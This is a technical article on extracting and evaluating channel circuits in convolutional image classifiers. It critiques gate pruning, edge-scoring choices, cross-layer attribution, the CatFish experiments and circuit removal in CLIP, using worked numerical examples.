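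Here *f*(*x*) is the network's probabilities, *f*(*x*;Λ) is its probabilities with the gates in place, and *L* is the cross-entropy between the two, which grows as they diverge. The sum runs over the layers. The second term penalizes every open gate, so a gate stays open only where closing it would increase the first term by more than the penalty it removes. The method doesn't use the correct label, so it can also explain misclassifications.

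All gates start at 1. Wang and colleagues run 30 steps of gradient descent with γ = 0.05 and keep the set of gate values with the lowest loss among those that leave the top prediction unchanged. If every set changes the prediction, they count all channels as critical. Gates can rise as high as 10 to compensate for removed channels.

On VGG-16, a plain network without skip connections, 13.51% of the channels were critical on average over the ImageNet validation images. For comparison, Wang and colleagues removed the channels with the smallest activations, 2% at a time, until the prediction changed, which left 88.77% of the channels. The difference shows that low activation is a poor guide to which channels can be removed, but some of it arises because the comparison method stops at the first changed prediction and can't amplify the channels that remain.

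The ablation test is better evidence, because it uses the original network without gates. Switching off the 1% of critical channels with the largest gates (0.13% of all channels) lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.84%. Switching off all critical channels brought accuracy close to zero. So these gates do mark channels that the network needs to classify the given image.

Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked with whole classes and used a simpler score. Their contribution index adds up the absolute gradients over a map:

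$$G_j = \sum_p\left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j(p)}\right|$$

They multiply this index by the channel's mean activation and keep the channels with the highest product. The formula resembles attribution, but attribution multiplies each activation by its gradient before summarising, while this formula summarises the two separately and then multiplies the results. A channel that is active only where its gradient is zero, and has a large gradient only where it is inactive, therefore scores high on both factors even though every product of activation and gradient is zero.

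Yu and colleagues tried this on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. They left the early layers whole, kept 52 of 512 channels in each of the last six convolutional layers, and set the constants of the output layer to zero. Without retraining, each reduced network accepted 98.6% of its class on average and wrongly accepted 11.0% of the other pictures. The remaining channels were enough to recognise nearly all pictures of a class, but not to reject other classes reliably. With ten equally common classes, about half of the pictures that such a network accepts belong to another class.

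Khakzar and colleagues then questioned the pruning objective behind the gates, which is to find a small set of neurons (single activations, in their usage) that reproduces the network's response. They argue that such a set may be unrelated to how the network processed the image. For example, a later neuron that computes ReLU(*p* − 2*q*) from earlier neurons *p* and *q* is inactive when *p* = *q* = 1. Pruning *q* raises its output to 1, so a neuron that played no part in the original response becomes part of the path.

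To show how far this can go, they wrote a greedy algorithm designed to fail. It repeatedly removes the neuron with the smallest attribution but keeps those with an attribution of exactly zero, so inactive neurons remain and may become active. In a test on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, the algorithm kept a tenth of the neurons, and about 69% of those had been inactive in the intact network. The share was about 8% with the gates of Wang and colleagues, started at 1. Gates started at random values deviated more from the original path.

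Redundancy suggests one reason why the start matters. Put gates on the two interchangeable channels above, so that the output is

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \lambda_u - \lambda_v)$$

Any pair of gates that adds up to 1 preserves the output and has the same penalty. If both gates start at 1, they shrink at the same rate and end near 0.5 each. If they start at 0.9 and 0.3, they end near 0.8 and 0.2, and a threshold might then discard the second channel.

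Khakzar and colleagues also looked at what the paths contain by examining each method's top neuron in the last convolutional layer for a photograph of a bird. When they ranked neurons by attribution or integrated gradients, the top neuron responded to a bird's eye. When they pruned with gates that started at 1, the top neuron responded to feathers. The top neurons from the other pruning methods had no visible connection to the picture.

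The greedy algorithm proves that the pruning objective allows meaningless solutions, but a sensible optimiser may not find them, and 8% is the fairer figure for the method as published. The view that inactive neurons are irrelevant also depends on using zero as the baseline. If channel 4 in the worked example averaged 2 over all images, its inactivity on this photograph would lower the score by 10 compared with a typical image, which is a larger effect than any other channel has. The criticism that pruning can create activity the original network never had doesn't depend on a baseline, and a path that runs through such activity is an artefact.

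An alternative is to select neurons by contribution. Attribution and integrated gradients agreed increasingly towards the end of the network and differed mainly in the early layers. This is expected because fewer ReLUs lie between a late layer and the score.

Later work has mostly followed the advice to score contributions. Anani and colleagues use relevance as their default. Suhail and colleagues rank by activation energy and also collect gradients. Before ranking, they hide as much of the photograph as possible without changing the prediction. In one example with a dog, about 5% of the pixels remained and the network's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. The ranking therefore describes the network's response to a mostly blank picture, which is an unusual input. *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (2024) traces paths from single pixels of small images and reports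 that these paths can match parts of an object with locations in the picture. Other methods score edges or individual kernels, and *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes the kernel version as the same routine of scoring, sorting and keeping the top kernels.

### A fixed budget per layer

Most of these methods end by keeping the top *K* channels, or the top fraction *K*, of each layer. In the four residual stages of ResNet-101, a budget of 10% keeps 26, 51, 102 and 205 channels. As with five channels per layer, the selection rule sets these numbers, not the network. Anani and colleagues list using a single *K* for all layers as a limitation and suggest a separate budget for each layer.

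The cut can also separate channels with nearly equal scores. If the third- and fourth-ranked channels in a layer score 1.01 and 1.00, a budget of three channels keeps the third and drops the fourth, and a slightly different set of photographs could reverse their order.

Khakzar and colleagues rank neurons across the whole network, so the circuit can keep more neurons in some layers than in others. This requires scores that are comparable across layers. Integrated gradients are comparable because in each layer they add up to the difference between the actual response and the response with that layer set to zero. Mean activations are unsuitable because they have no common unit, even within a layer. A global ranking may leave a layer with no neurons, which disconnects the circuit if the network has no skip connections.

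Many researchers try a range of budgets. Anani and colleagues find that as *K* grows, the circuit's accuracy rises, peaks and then falls. They attribute the fall to competing or spurious features that enter late. The four-channel example shows the same pattern. Adding channels in order of their signed contributions gives scores of 6, 7, 7 and 3, and the score drops at the end because the last channel is evidence against the class.

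In the same experiments, Anani and colleagues extracted circuits for 100 ImageNet classes, set all other channels to zero, and recorded the best accuracy over all budgets. The figures below compare the scores under plain top-*K* selection, without the stability procedure that is the paper's main subject. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that fool classifiers, and OOD-CV shows familiar objects in unusual settings, poses and weather.

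| Test images | Full network | Relevance | Activation | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 80% | 81% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 20% | 24% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 36% | 44% |

On ordinary photographs the choice of score makes little difference, partly because the best budget there was 70% of all channels, and any three lists of that length overlap heavily. On the difficult images relevance does far better, but the test favours it. Each circuit is tested only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "minivan" would reach 100% on the minivan test. This is also how a circuit can beat the full network by such a margin. Relevance does find channels that raise the class's score, but checking whether those channels also distinguish the class from similar ones would require pictures of other classes.

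## What does an edge between two channels stand for?

After choosing its channels, an extraction method draws edges between them. An edge from a wheel channel to a car channel may mean that the network uses wheels to detect cars, as readers will naturally assume, but it may mean only that the two channels were active on the same photographs, or that the method chose both.

Six kinds of edge are common. In the table, *i* is the source channel in the earlier layer, *j* is the target channel in the later one, and $\bar a$ is the average of a channel's activation map on one image. $E_i$ is the source's activation energy, and $r_i$ is the replacement value in an ablation.

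| Kind of edge | Strength from *i* to *j* | What a strong edge supports |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel size | $\lVert K_{ij}\rVert_1 = \sum_d \lvert K_{ij}(d)\rvert$ | The network has weights through which *i* can affect *j* |
| Kernel size times source activation | $\lVert K_{ij}\rVert_1\,E_i$ | Those weights exist, and *i* was active on this image |
| Co-activation | $\mathrm{corr}(\bar a_i, \bar a_j)$ over the images | *i* and *j* tend to be active on the same images |
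| Attribution | $\sum_p a_i(p)\,\partial \bar a_j/\partial a_i(p)$ | By a straight-line estimate, *i* raises or lowers *j* by this much |
| Ablation | $\bar a_j - \bar a_j(a_i \leftarrow r_i)$ | Replacing *i* changes *j* by this much on this image |
| Inherited | 1 if the method kept both channels, otherwise 0 | Each channel scored well by itself |

Edges are least informative when the circuit simply inherits them from the network. For methods that select channels, Anani and colleagues define the circuit as the kept channels plus every network edge between two kept channels. In ResNet-101 with a budget of 10%, this allows 102 × 205 = 20,910 edges between the last two residual stages. The paper's stability guarantee covers which channels belong to the circuit, not whether any particular edge carries a signal.

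Some edges are there only to help draw the graph. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022) links the 7.5% of channel pairs with the most similar activity, then adds links until the graph is connected, so that a layout algorithm can place the channels on a plane. These edges work for a map of similar channels, but they don't represent connections in the network.

Ablating a channel cuts all its outgoing edges at once. In their work on language models, Makou and colleagues ablate a single edge by replacing only what the source sends to one target. In a convolutional layer, the equivalent with zero as the replacement is to set the kernel connecting the two channels to zero during a run. Ablating the whole channel or only this edge has the same effect on the target in the next layer, but the effects on the class score can differ a lot because the source may feed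 hundreds of other channels.

### A road channel that the car channel ignores

In a hypothetical set of 100 images, three channels (wheel, road and car) are each either on (1) or off (0). The wheel and road channels are both on in 40 images, only wheel is on in 10, only road is on in 10, and both are off in 40. The car channel has a weight of 1 from wheel and 0 from road, so it always has the same value as the wheel channel.

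The road and car channels are each active in half the images, and both are active in 40%. Their covariance is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. Each has a standard deviation of 0.5, so their correlation is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. Many researchers would call that a strong relationship, but ablating the road channel does not change the car channel.

| Edge score, averaged over the images where needed | Wheel to car | Road to car |
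|---|---|---|
| Kernel size | 1 | 0 |
| Kernel size times source activation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share of images with both on | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution | 0.5 | 0 |
| Drop in the car channel when the source is set to zero | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inherited, if the method ranks by mean activation | 1 | 1 |

The last row follows because the wheel and road channels have the same mean activation, so a cutoff on that score keeps both or neither.

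Correlation at least ranks wheel above road here, because in the 20 images where wheel and road differ, the car channel always matches wheel. A concept dataset for "car" may contain no such images. If every photograph shows a car on a road, all three channels are always on, so their variance is zero and the correlation is 0 divided by 0. Cosine similarity is still defined, because it doesn't subtract the averages, but it equals 1 for both edges. Real activations vary between photographs, so in practice a program will return some correlation, but it will reflect differences among pictures of cars, such as how large the car is in the frame.

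The correlation also depends on images that show neither object. If one drops the 40 images in which everything is off, road and car are each on in 50 of the remaining 60, and both are on in 40. Their correlation falls from 0.6 to −0.2, although the network and the remaining images are unchanged. Anyone who reports a co-activation edge should therefore report which images were used to compute it, including the ones without the object.

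The weight from road to car is zero in this example by assumption. A trained classifier could well have a positive weight there, since roads are useful evidence for cars in photographs. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019), a system for drawing graphs of the channels behind each class, shows such a case in InceptionV1. Its graph for the tench, a fish, includes a channel for hands holding fish, with connections from channels for people and for scales. A background feature can have a real edge to the object, and we cannot tell from co-activation whether it does.

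### A dog channel that switches the car channel off

Measuring co-activation can also miss a real connection. Suppose the car channel computes ReLU(wheel − 2 × dog), so that a dog in the picture suppresses it. Of 100 new images, 50 show wheels alone, 10 show wheels and a dog, 10 show a dog alone, 20 show a goldfish, and 10 show none of these. The car channel is on in the 50 images with wheels alone and never fires together with the dog channel, so a method based on joint firing would miss the edge from the dog channel to the car channel.

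The correlation between dog and car is −0.5, but this alone does not show inhibition. A goldfish channel with zero weight to the car channel is also on in 20 images, never together with the car channel, and has the same correlation with it. Most objects in ImageNet rarely share a picture with a minivan, so most unconnected channels would be expected to have a negative correlation with the car channel.

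Ablation distinguishes the two. Setting the dog channel to zero turns on the car channel in the 10 images with wheels and a dog, while setting the goldfish channel to zero has no effect. Attribution fails when computed for the car channel's output, because the ReLU is off wherever the dog channel is on, so the gradient there is zero. Attribution computed for the sum before the ReLU gives −2 on every image with a dog.

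Scores built from absolute values have the opposite fault. The size of the dog kernel is 2, twice that of the wheel kernel, so a diagram of kernel sizes would show the dog channel as the car channel's main input without showing that the input is negative. *Granular Concept Circuits* measures edges by zero ablation and then replaces negative effects with zero, which removes inhibition from the diagram. In InceptionV1's dog-head circuit, this would remove the edges through which the left-facing and right-facing pathways inhibit each other.

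The choice of images also matters when measuring inhibition. On a dataset of cars without dogs, the dog channel is off, so zero ablation and attribution both give the edge a score of zero, and the connection is visible only in the kernel.

### How EXP-CAM draws its edges

EXP-CAM, the method by Suhail and colleagues, takes as its nodes the top *k* channels of each block by activation energy on the masked photograph. The strength of an edge is the size of the kernel times the energy of the source. For the last step, from pooled channel *j* to class *c*, the strength is

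$$\lvert w_{cj}\rvert\,\lvert \bar a_j\rvert$$

This score correctly gives the road channel an edge of zero, because its kernel is all zeros. But it cannot show inhibition, and it ignores how the weights are arranged inside the kernel. In the earlier car example, the window kernel had a weight of +0.5 above and −0.3 below. A window response of 2 above a position adds 1.0 to the car channel there, and the same response below it subtracts 0.6. The kernel size is 0.8 and the energy is 2 in both cases, so EXP-CAM assigns both a strength of 1.6.

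The target's activation isn't in the formula either. It only affects whether the target is among the top *k*. Because the source energy multiplies all the edges that leave a channel, their relative strengths are the same on every photograph. The image only changes which channels appear and how thick the lines from each one are overall.

Suhail and colleagues also describe a version that multiplies the kernel by the size of the gradient at the target, to include the target's influence on the class. The abstract *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation and Circuit Discovery* gives the same edge score using only the forward pass.

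The evidence for the circuits is limited to one worked example, a photograph of an Entlebucher mountain dog in ResNet-18. Suhail and colleagues show the graph from the full photograph beside the graph from the masked one, and interpret the second as the dominant pathways for the decision. The two graphs would be expected to look somewhat alike, because the mask is trained so that the activations on the masked picture match those on the original. The network becomes more confident on the masked picture, which supports the claim that the remaining pixels are enough for the prediction. Suhail and colleagues also describe the subcircuit as one that "suffices for the prediction", but they report no run with everything else ablated, which would be needed to test whether the remaining channels and edges are enough.

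The paper's other results, including the comparisons with heatmap methods, are about the masks. EXP-CAM may still be useful for seeing which channels are active on the important part of a picture.

### From a map to a number

Both a channel's activation and its contribution to the next layer are grids of values, and an edge needs a single number. The contribution of source *i* to target *j* at position *p*, before the bias and the ReLU, is

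$$m_{ij}(p) = \sum_d K_{ij}(d)\,a_i(p+d)$$

Hohman and colleagues consider this map's sum, its norm (the square root of the summed squares) and its maximum. They choose the maximum because it measures how strongly a feature is present, while the sum would also reflect how many places it appears in.

For a single window response of 2 and the two-cell kernel above, the map contains one value of 1.0, one of −0.6 and zeros elsewhere. Its maximum is 1.0, its sum is 0.4, and its norm is about 1.17. If the kernel's weights added up to zero, the sum of the map would also be zero, no matter how strongly the channel responded to the right arrangement.

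The maximum has a different weakness, which is that it ignores where each contribution peaks. In a picture of an upright car, the window and wheel contributions both reach 1.0 at the same position, between the windows and the wheels, and together they activate the car channel strongly. In a picture of an overturned car, each also reaches 1.0, but one peaks above the car and the other below it, so they don't add together at any position. Both edges still have a strength of 1.0 in both pictures. Reading every contribution at the position where the target channel peaks avoids this problem.

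For each image of a class and each target channel, *Summit* then picks the five source channels with the largest contributions. The weight of an edge is the number of images in the class for which its source is picked for its target. *Summit* always picks five sources, even on an image where all contributions are small or the target is inactive. Hohman and colleagues partly compensate for this at the next stage, where they rank the channels in the graph with an algorithm that uses the channels' activations as well as the edges.

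Position matters just as much for co-activation, because two channels can be active at opposite ends of the same photograph. A 3 by 3 kernel connects only neighbouring positions, so a direct connection between the two channels can't cause co-activation at distant positions.

### Co-activation in NeuroCartography

*NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) makes the clearest use of co-activation between channels. It groups the channels of InceptionV1 that detect the same thing and places related channels close together on a map.

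Park and colleagues group channels within a layer in two stages. First, they collect the 200 ImageNet photographs that activate each channel most. They measure the overlap between two channels' sets as the number of photographs in both divided by the number in either, and use a hashing technique to find pairs with a high overlap without comparing every pair. In the second stage, they repeat the comparison with positions instead of photographs. They mark where each channel is active on a sample of images and group channels whose marked areas largely coincide.

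Park and colleagues use the example of cars and roads to explain why the second stage is needed. A car channel and a road channel may share many of their top photographs, but they are active in different parts of the photograph, so the second stage separates them. It also separates curve detectors of different orientations, which the first stage groups together.

For the map, they gather the channels that have a given photograph among their top 200, sample pairs from this list, and train a vector for each channel so that sampled pairs end up close together and random pairs far apart. If *a* often pairs with *b*, and *b* with *c*, then *a* and *c* also end up close, even if they rarely pair. This is reasonable for a map of related concepts, but it would be a bad way to infer which channels are connected. A wheel channel may be active with a road channel, and the road channel with a traffic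 light channel, even if the network has no path from the wheel channel to the traffic light channel. One isolated cluster on the map consists of channels from several layers that respond to watermarks, the faint logos that photo agencies print across pictures. These channels are often active together but seldom with channels that respond to the contents of the picture.

Park and colleagues follow *Summit* for the edges of their circuit diagrams, rather than using co-activation. They measure the contribution through the kernel and average it over the pairs of channels in two groups. So even in this system, the edges between layers depend on both weights and activations.

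Another tool in *NeuroCartography* comes closer to an experiment. The user picks a group of channels, and the system sets every value in their activation maps to 1 and passes these values forward through the kernels, without a photograph. Activity from a "dog face" group in the middle of the network spread to later channels for furry faces and for bears' faces. This demonstrates a path through the weights, but no photograph puts a dog's face at every position at once. A uniform map also makes a kernel's positive and negative weights partly cancel, so the window kernel above would contribute only 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 per unit of activation.

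To evaluate the groups, Park and colleagues showed 244 online workers image patches from six channels and asked which ones belonged together. One of the six was usually an intruder. Workers wrongly included it 11.8% of the time for the system's groups and 6.1% of the time for groups that people had picked by hand. When the sets were purely random, workers saw a pattern 30.6% of the time. The groups evidently make sense to people, but the study did not test whether the edges between them are right.

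### Skip connections

In a ResNet, a kernel diagram leaves out the skip connection, which can carry most of a channel's value. If channel 12 enters a block with the value 5 and the convolutions add 0.5, the kernels account for only 0.5 of the 5.5 at the output. The edge formula in EXP-CAM has no term for the skip connection, although the worked example is a ResNet.

Co-activation, by contrast, can overstate the block's contribution. Channel 12 at the input and channel 12 at the output will correlate strongly, whether or not the block does anything interesting, because they are largely the same number. Ablating the channel at the input and measuring the output gives the correct total effect, but it combines the effects of the skip connection and the convolutions. Measuring the convolutions' contribution requires cutting the skip connection and the kernels separately.

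Skip connections also make it harder to say which channels are neighbours. If the ReLUs leave the sums unchanged, the input of the third block is the original input plus what the first and second blocks added, so the first block feeds the third directly. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which studies vision transformers, treats such connections as the edges of the circuit. It selects them by activation patching, which replaces activations with those from a version of the image without the object. For ResNets, Park and colleagues suggest edges that skip layers as a possible extension of their graphs.

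### When co-activation is good evidence

Neuroscientists often have to infer connections from joint activity because they can't see all the wiring. In a classifier every kernel is available, so there is seldom a good reason to infer from co-activation whether two channels in successive layers are connected. Co-activation is more useful for comparing channels within a layer, which don't feed each other, and for checking whether a connection with large kernel weights is used on the images of interest.

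Joint activity is decent evidence of a connection if the images include wheels without roads and roads without wheels, if the activity occurs at positions that the kernel can link, and if it persists when the other inputs are held fixed. In the 100 images of the first example, the relationship between road and car disappears when one looks at images with and without wheels separately. Even if joint activity meets all three conditions, someone still has to show that changing the source changes the target, and in which direction. A negative result from a single ablation doesn't rule out a connection, because redundancy can hide a real one.

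*Granular Concept Circuits* requires both kinds of evidence. The first condition is that setting the source to zero lowers the target's activation by an unusually large amount compared with other targets. The second is that enough of the source's top images are also among the target's:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\lvert T_i \cap T_j\rvert}{\lvert T_i\rvert}$$

where $T_i$ is the set of images that activate channel *i* most. In the first example, 40 of the 50 images that activate the road channel also activate the car channel, so road passes the second condition with 0.8. It fails the first, and the method correctly draws no edge.

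*Granular Concept Circuits* adds the second condition because ablation alone also finds links between channels with no apparent common meaning. Those links may be hard to interpret, but they are part of what the network computes. The filter can also drop edges that a person would want to see. If the top images of a wheel channel are all bicycles and those of a car channel are all minivans, the overlap is zero even if the car channel depends on wheels. The paper sets the threshold at the average overlap in the target's layer and warns that a higher one could remove valid connections, especially where channels respond to several things. The first condition divides each effect by the sum of the source's effects on all targets, so a source that barely affects anything can still have an edge that looks strong.

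The paper also tested edges in the last block of ResNet-50. Removing edges in order of their ablation score lowered the network's performance, and adding them in the same order improved it. Performance changed slightly faster when the edges came from the gradient-based method of Rajaram and colleagues. That is a point in favour of attribution, which also needs far fewer runs, although the comparison covers only one block of one network.

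However, edges that score well individually may not form a good circuit. Makou and colleagues note that a method which scores each edge separately and keeps the top *k* can return pieces that don't connect. In their language models with more than 160 million parameters, circuits from one such gradient-based method recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy. Circuits of the same size from Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, which removes edges one by one and checks the output each time, recovered 79–99%. *Granular Concept Circuits* avoids disconnected pieces by starting from one strongly active channel and following edges forward until none pass both conditions.

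## How does cross-layer attribution find the car circuit automatically?

Cross-layer attribution keeps a circuit connected by choosing each channel for its connections to channels already in the circuit. Rajaram and colleagues presented the method at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and released a fuller version in 2024. The user supplies images that share an object, a few successive layers to search, and a number *k* of channels to keep in each layer. The search doesn't use class scores, so it works for features without a class of their own, such as "car" in ImageNet. But it also doesn't check whether the chosen channels affect the output, which requires a separate ablation experiment.

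### The attribution matrix

For each pair of neighbouring layers, the algorithm fills in a table with one row for every channel *m* of the earlier layer and one column for every channel *n* of the later one. The entry is

$$T_{mn} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{p} \big|a_m(p;x)\big|\;\frac{\partial \lVert a_n(x)\rVert_2}{\partial a_m(p;x)}$$

where $\lVert a_n(x)\rVert_2$ is the norm of the target's activation map on image *x*, the same quantity as the activation energy in EXP-CAM. (The pseudocode of Rajaram and colleagues leaves out the positions *p*. Summing over them is the natural way to get a single number.) This is activation times gradient again, with the target channel's norm in place of the class score.

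Taking the gradient of the norm gives each position *q* of the target's map a weight:

$$\frac{\partial \lVert a_n\rVert_2}{\partial a_m(p)} = \sum_q \frac{a_n(q)}{\lVert a_n\rVert_2}\,\frac{\partial a_n(q)}{\partial a_m(p)}$$

If the map has the values 3 and 4 at two positions and zero elsewhere, the norm is 5 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, so contributions count most where the target is most active. This handles the overturned car, whose windows and wheels contribute at different positions. The car channel is zero at those positions, so neither part is credited with activating it.

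The absolute value applies only to the activation. In InceptionV1 it changes nothing, since activations after a ReLU are never negative. The gradient keeps its sign, so a channel that inhibits the target gets a negative score.

The scores also depend on the scale of the target, so ranking targets by score has part of the same problem as ranking by activation.

### One sweep through a small matrix

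The algorithm then chooses the channels:

1. In the first layer, keep the *k* channels whose scores add up to the most over the whole next layer.
2. Move towards the output. In each layer, keep the *k* channels that receive the most from the channels just chosen in the layer before.
3. Sweep back towards the input, and in each layer keep the *k* channels that contribute the most to the chosen channels of the layer after.
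4. Sweep towards the output again as in step 2. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a complete round changes nothing.

Here is a made-up matrix for two layers, with *k* = 2:

| From \ to | Car | Van | Road | Tree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car window | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Wheel | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Rough texture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The algorithm first chooses rough texture and car window, which have the highest totals. From these two, car receives 6, van 5, road 4 and tree 4, so the algorithm keeps car and van. It then goes backward and compares how much each earlier channel contributes to car and van: car window contributes 8, wheel 7, rough texture 3 and sky 0. Wheel therefore replaces rough texture, which contributes a little to everything. When the algorithm goes forward again, car and van still receive the most, and another round changes nothing.

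If the score from rough texture to road were 7 instead of 3, the first choice would stay the same, but road would receive 8, car 6 and van 5, so the algorithm would keep road and car. On the way back, rough texture would contribute 8 to these two, car window 6 and wheel 5. The search would stop with rough texture and car window feeding road and car. The four scores in this circuit add up to 14, but car window and wheel feeding car and van would give 15, so the search can stop at a circuit that doesn't have the highest total.

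The algorithm uses only images with cars, which is a gap in its design. A strong road pathway can therefore enter the "car circuit" if the photographs show cars on roads.

With three layers, the published loop may never end. It chooses the middle layer's channels by their scores with the layer after it on the way back and with the layer before it on the way forward, and the two choices can disagree. For example, suppose *k* = 1 and the first layer has channels *a* and *b*, the middle layer has *p*, *q*, *r* and *t*, and the last layer has *u* and *v*. Let the scores be 2 for *a*→*p*, *b*→*r*, *q*→*u* and *t*→*v*, 1 for *a*→*t*, *b*→*q*, *p*→*u* and *r*→*v*, and 0 for all other pairs. One round changes the circuit from *a*, *p*, *u* to *b*, *r*, *v*, and the next changes it back. Scoring the middle layer against both neighbouring layers at once, as the paper's prose describes, would prevent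 this except when there are ties, because the total score inside the circuit could then never fall. The search did converge when it was run on the photographs of cars.

### The car circuit

Rajaram and colleagues ran the algorithm on 25 photographs from each of their four car classes, over layers mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d of InceptionV1. With *k* = 5, the circuit has 15 channels. Four of them are the channels Olah and colleagues found by hand, three in mixed4b and the car detector in mixed4c. The other eleven also respond selectively to cars or parts of cars, according to the paper.

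Five channels drawn at random from the 512 in mixed4b would include all three hand-found channels about once in two million draws, so luck doesn't explain the match. But the two methods share some of their evidence. Olah and colleagues chose channels that respond to parts of cars and have large weights to a car detector. Cross-layer attribution multiplies activity on photographs of cars by a gradient that comes from the same weights, so one would expect it to find the same channels.

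The agreement shows that the connections are in use on real photographs. The kernels alone could not show this, because they don't indicate how active their inputs are. The agreement doesn't settle whether the other eleven channels belong in the circuit, because nobody claimed that the hand-traced circuit was complete. Conmy and colleagues similarly warn that people who trace circuits by hand in language models probably include some unnecessary edges and miss more important ones, so their circuits are an imperfect standard for comparison.

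A circuit that overlaps heavily with a good reference circuit may still fail to preserve the model's behaviour, because a few missing edges can break it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compared two gradient-based methods on a small language model. Both recovered most of the components in circuits that researchers had found by intervention, but one method's circuits preserved the model's behaviour better when everything outside them received activations from altered inputs.

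The ablation experiment is therefore more informative. Rajaram and colleagues took images of sports cars and replaced the activations along every path in the circuit with activations from a random picture of a banana. They measured the change in the network's output with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. Ablating the circuit from cross-layer attribution changed the output more than ablating circuits of random channels, of channels with large weights, or of channels with high attribution to the car classes.

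This shows that information the network uses passes along these paths. It's weaker evidence that the information is about cars. KL divergence measures how much the output changes, but not which classes gain or lose probability, and banana activations both remove evidence for cars and add evidence for bananas. The comparison also favors cross-layer attribution, because that method selects channels with strong connections between them. Channels that each matter to a class score may have weak connections to one another, so replacing the paths between them would do little even if all the channels were important.

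### CatFish, a dataset with known parts

In an ordinary classifier, nobody knows beforehand which intermediate concepts the network uses. Rajaram and colleagues therefore built CatFish, a dataset whose classes are pairs of objects. They picked ten dissimilar ImageNet classes: tabby, tench, sports car, hotpot, shopping cart, petri dish, pajama, loafer, joystick and guillotine. They combined these into 20 pairs, such as tabby-joystick and sportscar-loafer. To make an image, they shrank one photograph from each class to 100 by 100 pixels and placed the two, without overlap, on a 300 by 300 pixel background in ImageNet's average colour. They then fine-tuned InceptionV1 on 60,000 of these images, 3,000 per pair.

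The search for one object's circuit covered the last three layers and used 25 images that each show the object twice, such as two tabbies. The model has no class for such a pair, so the images isolate the object without matching any output.

Rajaram and colleagues tested these circuits with an intervention that they call edge pruning:

1. Run the network on an image and store the activations in the first two layers of the circuit.
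2. Run it again with the circuit's channels in the first of these layers set to zero.
3. Compute the second layer, then restore the stored activations of all its channels outside the circuit.
4. Continue to the output as usual.

Setting a channel to zero normally affects every channel it feeds. Step 3 limits the effect to the circuit's channels in the second layer, so the procedure cuts only the edges between the two chosen sets. If the network relies on those edges to recognise tabbies, accuracy should fall on the classes that contain a tabby and stay the same on the others.

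The results for four ways of choosing the channels were as follows:

| Channels chosen | Effect on classes with the object | Effect on the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Negligible | No notable change reported |
| By largest weights | Negligible | No notable change reported |
| By highest activation | Clear drop in accuracy | Small rise |
| By cross-layer attribution | Much larger drop | Small rise |

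The small rise occurs because, after the intervention, the network less often mistakes an image from another class for one with a tabby. The sets chosen by activation and by attribution also differed considerably. Rajaram and colleagues conclude that some channels are very active on the images but have little effect on the output, and that the gradient excludes these channels from the circuit.

The two weaker baselines provide little information. If two layers have 800 channels each, two random sets of 50 have only 0.4% of the edges between them, so cutting those edges could hardly matter. A ranking by weights that starts from no particular detector would return the same channels for every object. Olah and colleagues instead began with a channel they knew responded to cars. The most active channels are a better comparison, but edge pruning still favours a method that selects channels with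 strong connections to each other.

Accuracy would also stay well above zero even if pruning completely stopped the network from detecting an object. When Rajaram and colleagues pruned the sports car circuit and showed the network images of a sports car and a loafer, it was about equally likely to choose any of the five classes with a loafer, so it would still be right about a fifth of the time. Tabby appears in four classes, paired with petri dish, pajama, joystick and hotpot, which occur in two, five, five and four classes respectively. If the network could no longer detect tabbies and guessed evenly among the classes with the other object, its average accuracy on these four classes would be 29%.

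This even spread is the strongest result of the experiment, because damage alone would not be expected to leave the network favouring classes with a loafer. The intervention removed one object from the prediction and left the other in place, as expected if the two objects have separable circuits. Rajaram and colleagues also found that pruning larger tabby circuits progressively lowered the probability of the correct class.

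They then ran the search on whole classes and found that the tabby-pajama circuit, for example, consists largely of channels from the tabby circuit and the pajama circuit. They suggest that the network builds its classes by combining circuits. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the images for the class contain both objects. We would therefore expect a score that depends on activation to be high for the channels of both, however the network uses them later.

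CatFish images are also much easier than ordinary photographs. The two objects have the same size, never overlap, and come from classes chosen to be dissimilar. Fine-tuning on pairs of ten objects strongly encourages the network to represent each object separately. Each patch is a whole shrunken photograph, so a sports car patch includes the road around the car. The plain background separates the two objects from each other but not from their usual surroundings, so a sports car circuit in CatFish could contain road channels and still pass every test.

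### Removing the text detector from CLIP

CLIP is a network that labels an image by comparing it with written descriptions. Words in the image can mislead it. For example, it may label an apple as an iPod if a piece of paper reading "iPod" is stuck to it. Rajaram and colleagues tested whether removing a circuit could prevent this. They had CLIP tell red traffic lights from green ones when text in the image named the wrong colour.

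Rajaram and colleagues obtained the text circuit from a small set of training images, which included ImageNet pictures with "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" written over them in random sizes, colours and positions. They held out the misleading images for the test. Removing the text circuit from the third layer raised accuracy on the misleading images from 3% to 87%, and they report that this pruned only 6% of that layer's edges.

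With two possible answers, guessing would give about 50%. At 3%, the text was deciding almost every answer, so the rise to 87% is too large to attribute to general damage. The network must still have been using the colour of the light. However, the result comes from a sweep over three layers and many circuit sizes, and new images might need a different setting. The test also used the same two phrases that were used to find the circuit, so it doesn't show that the channels detect text in general.

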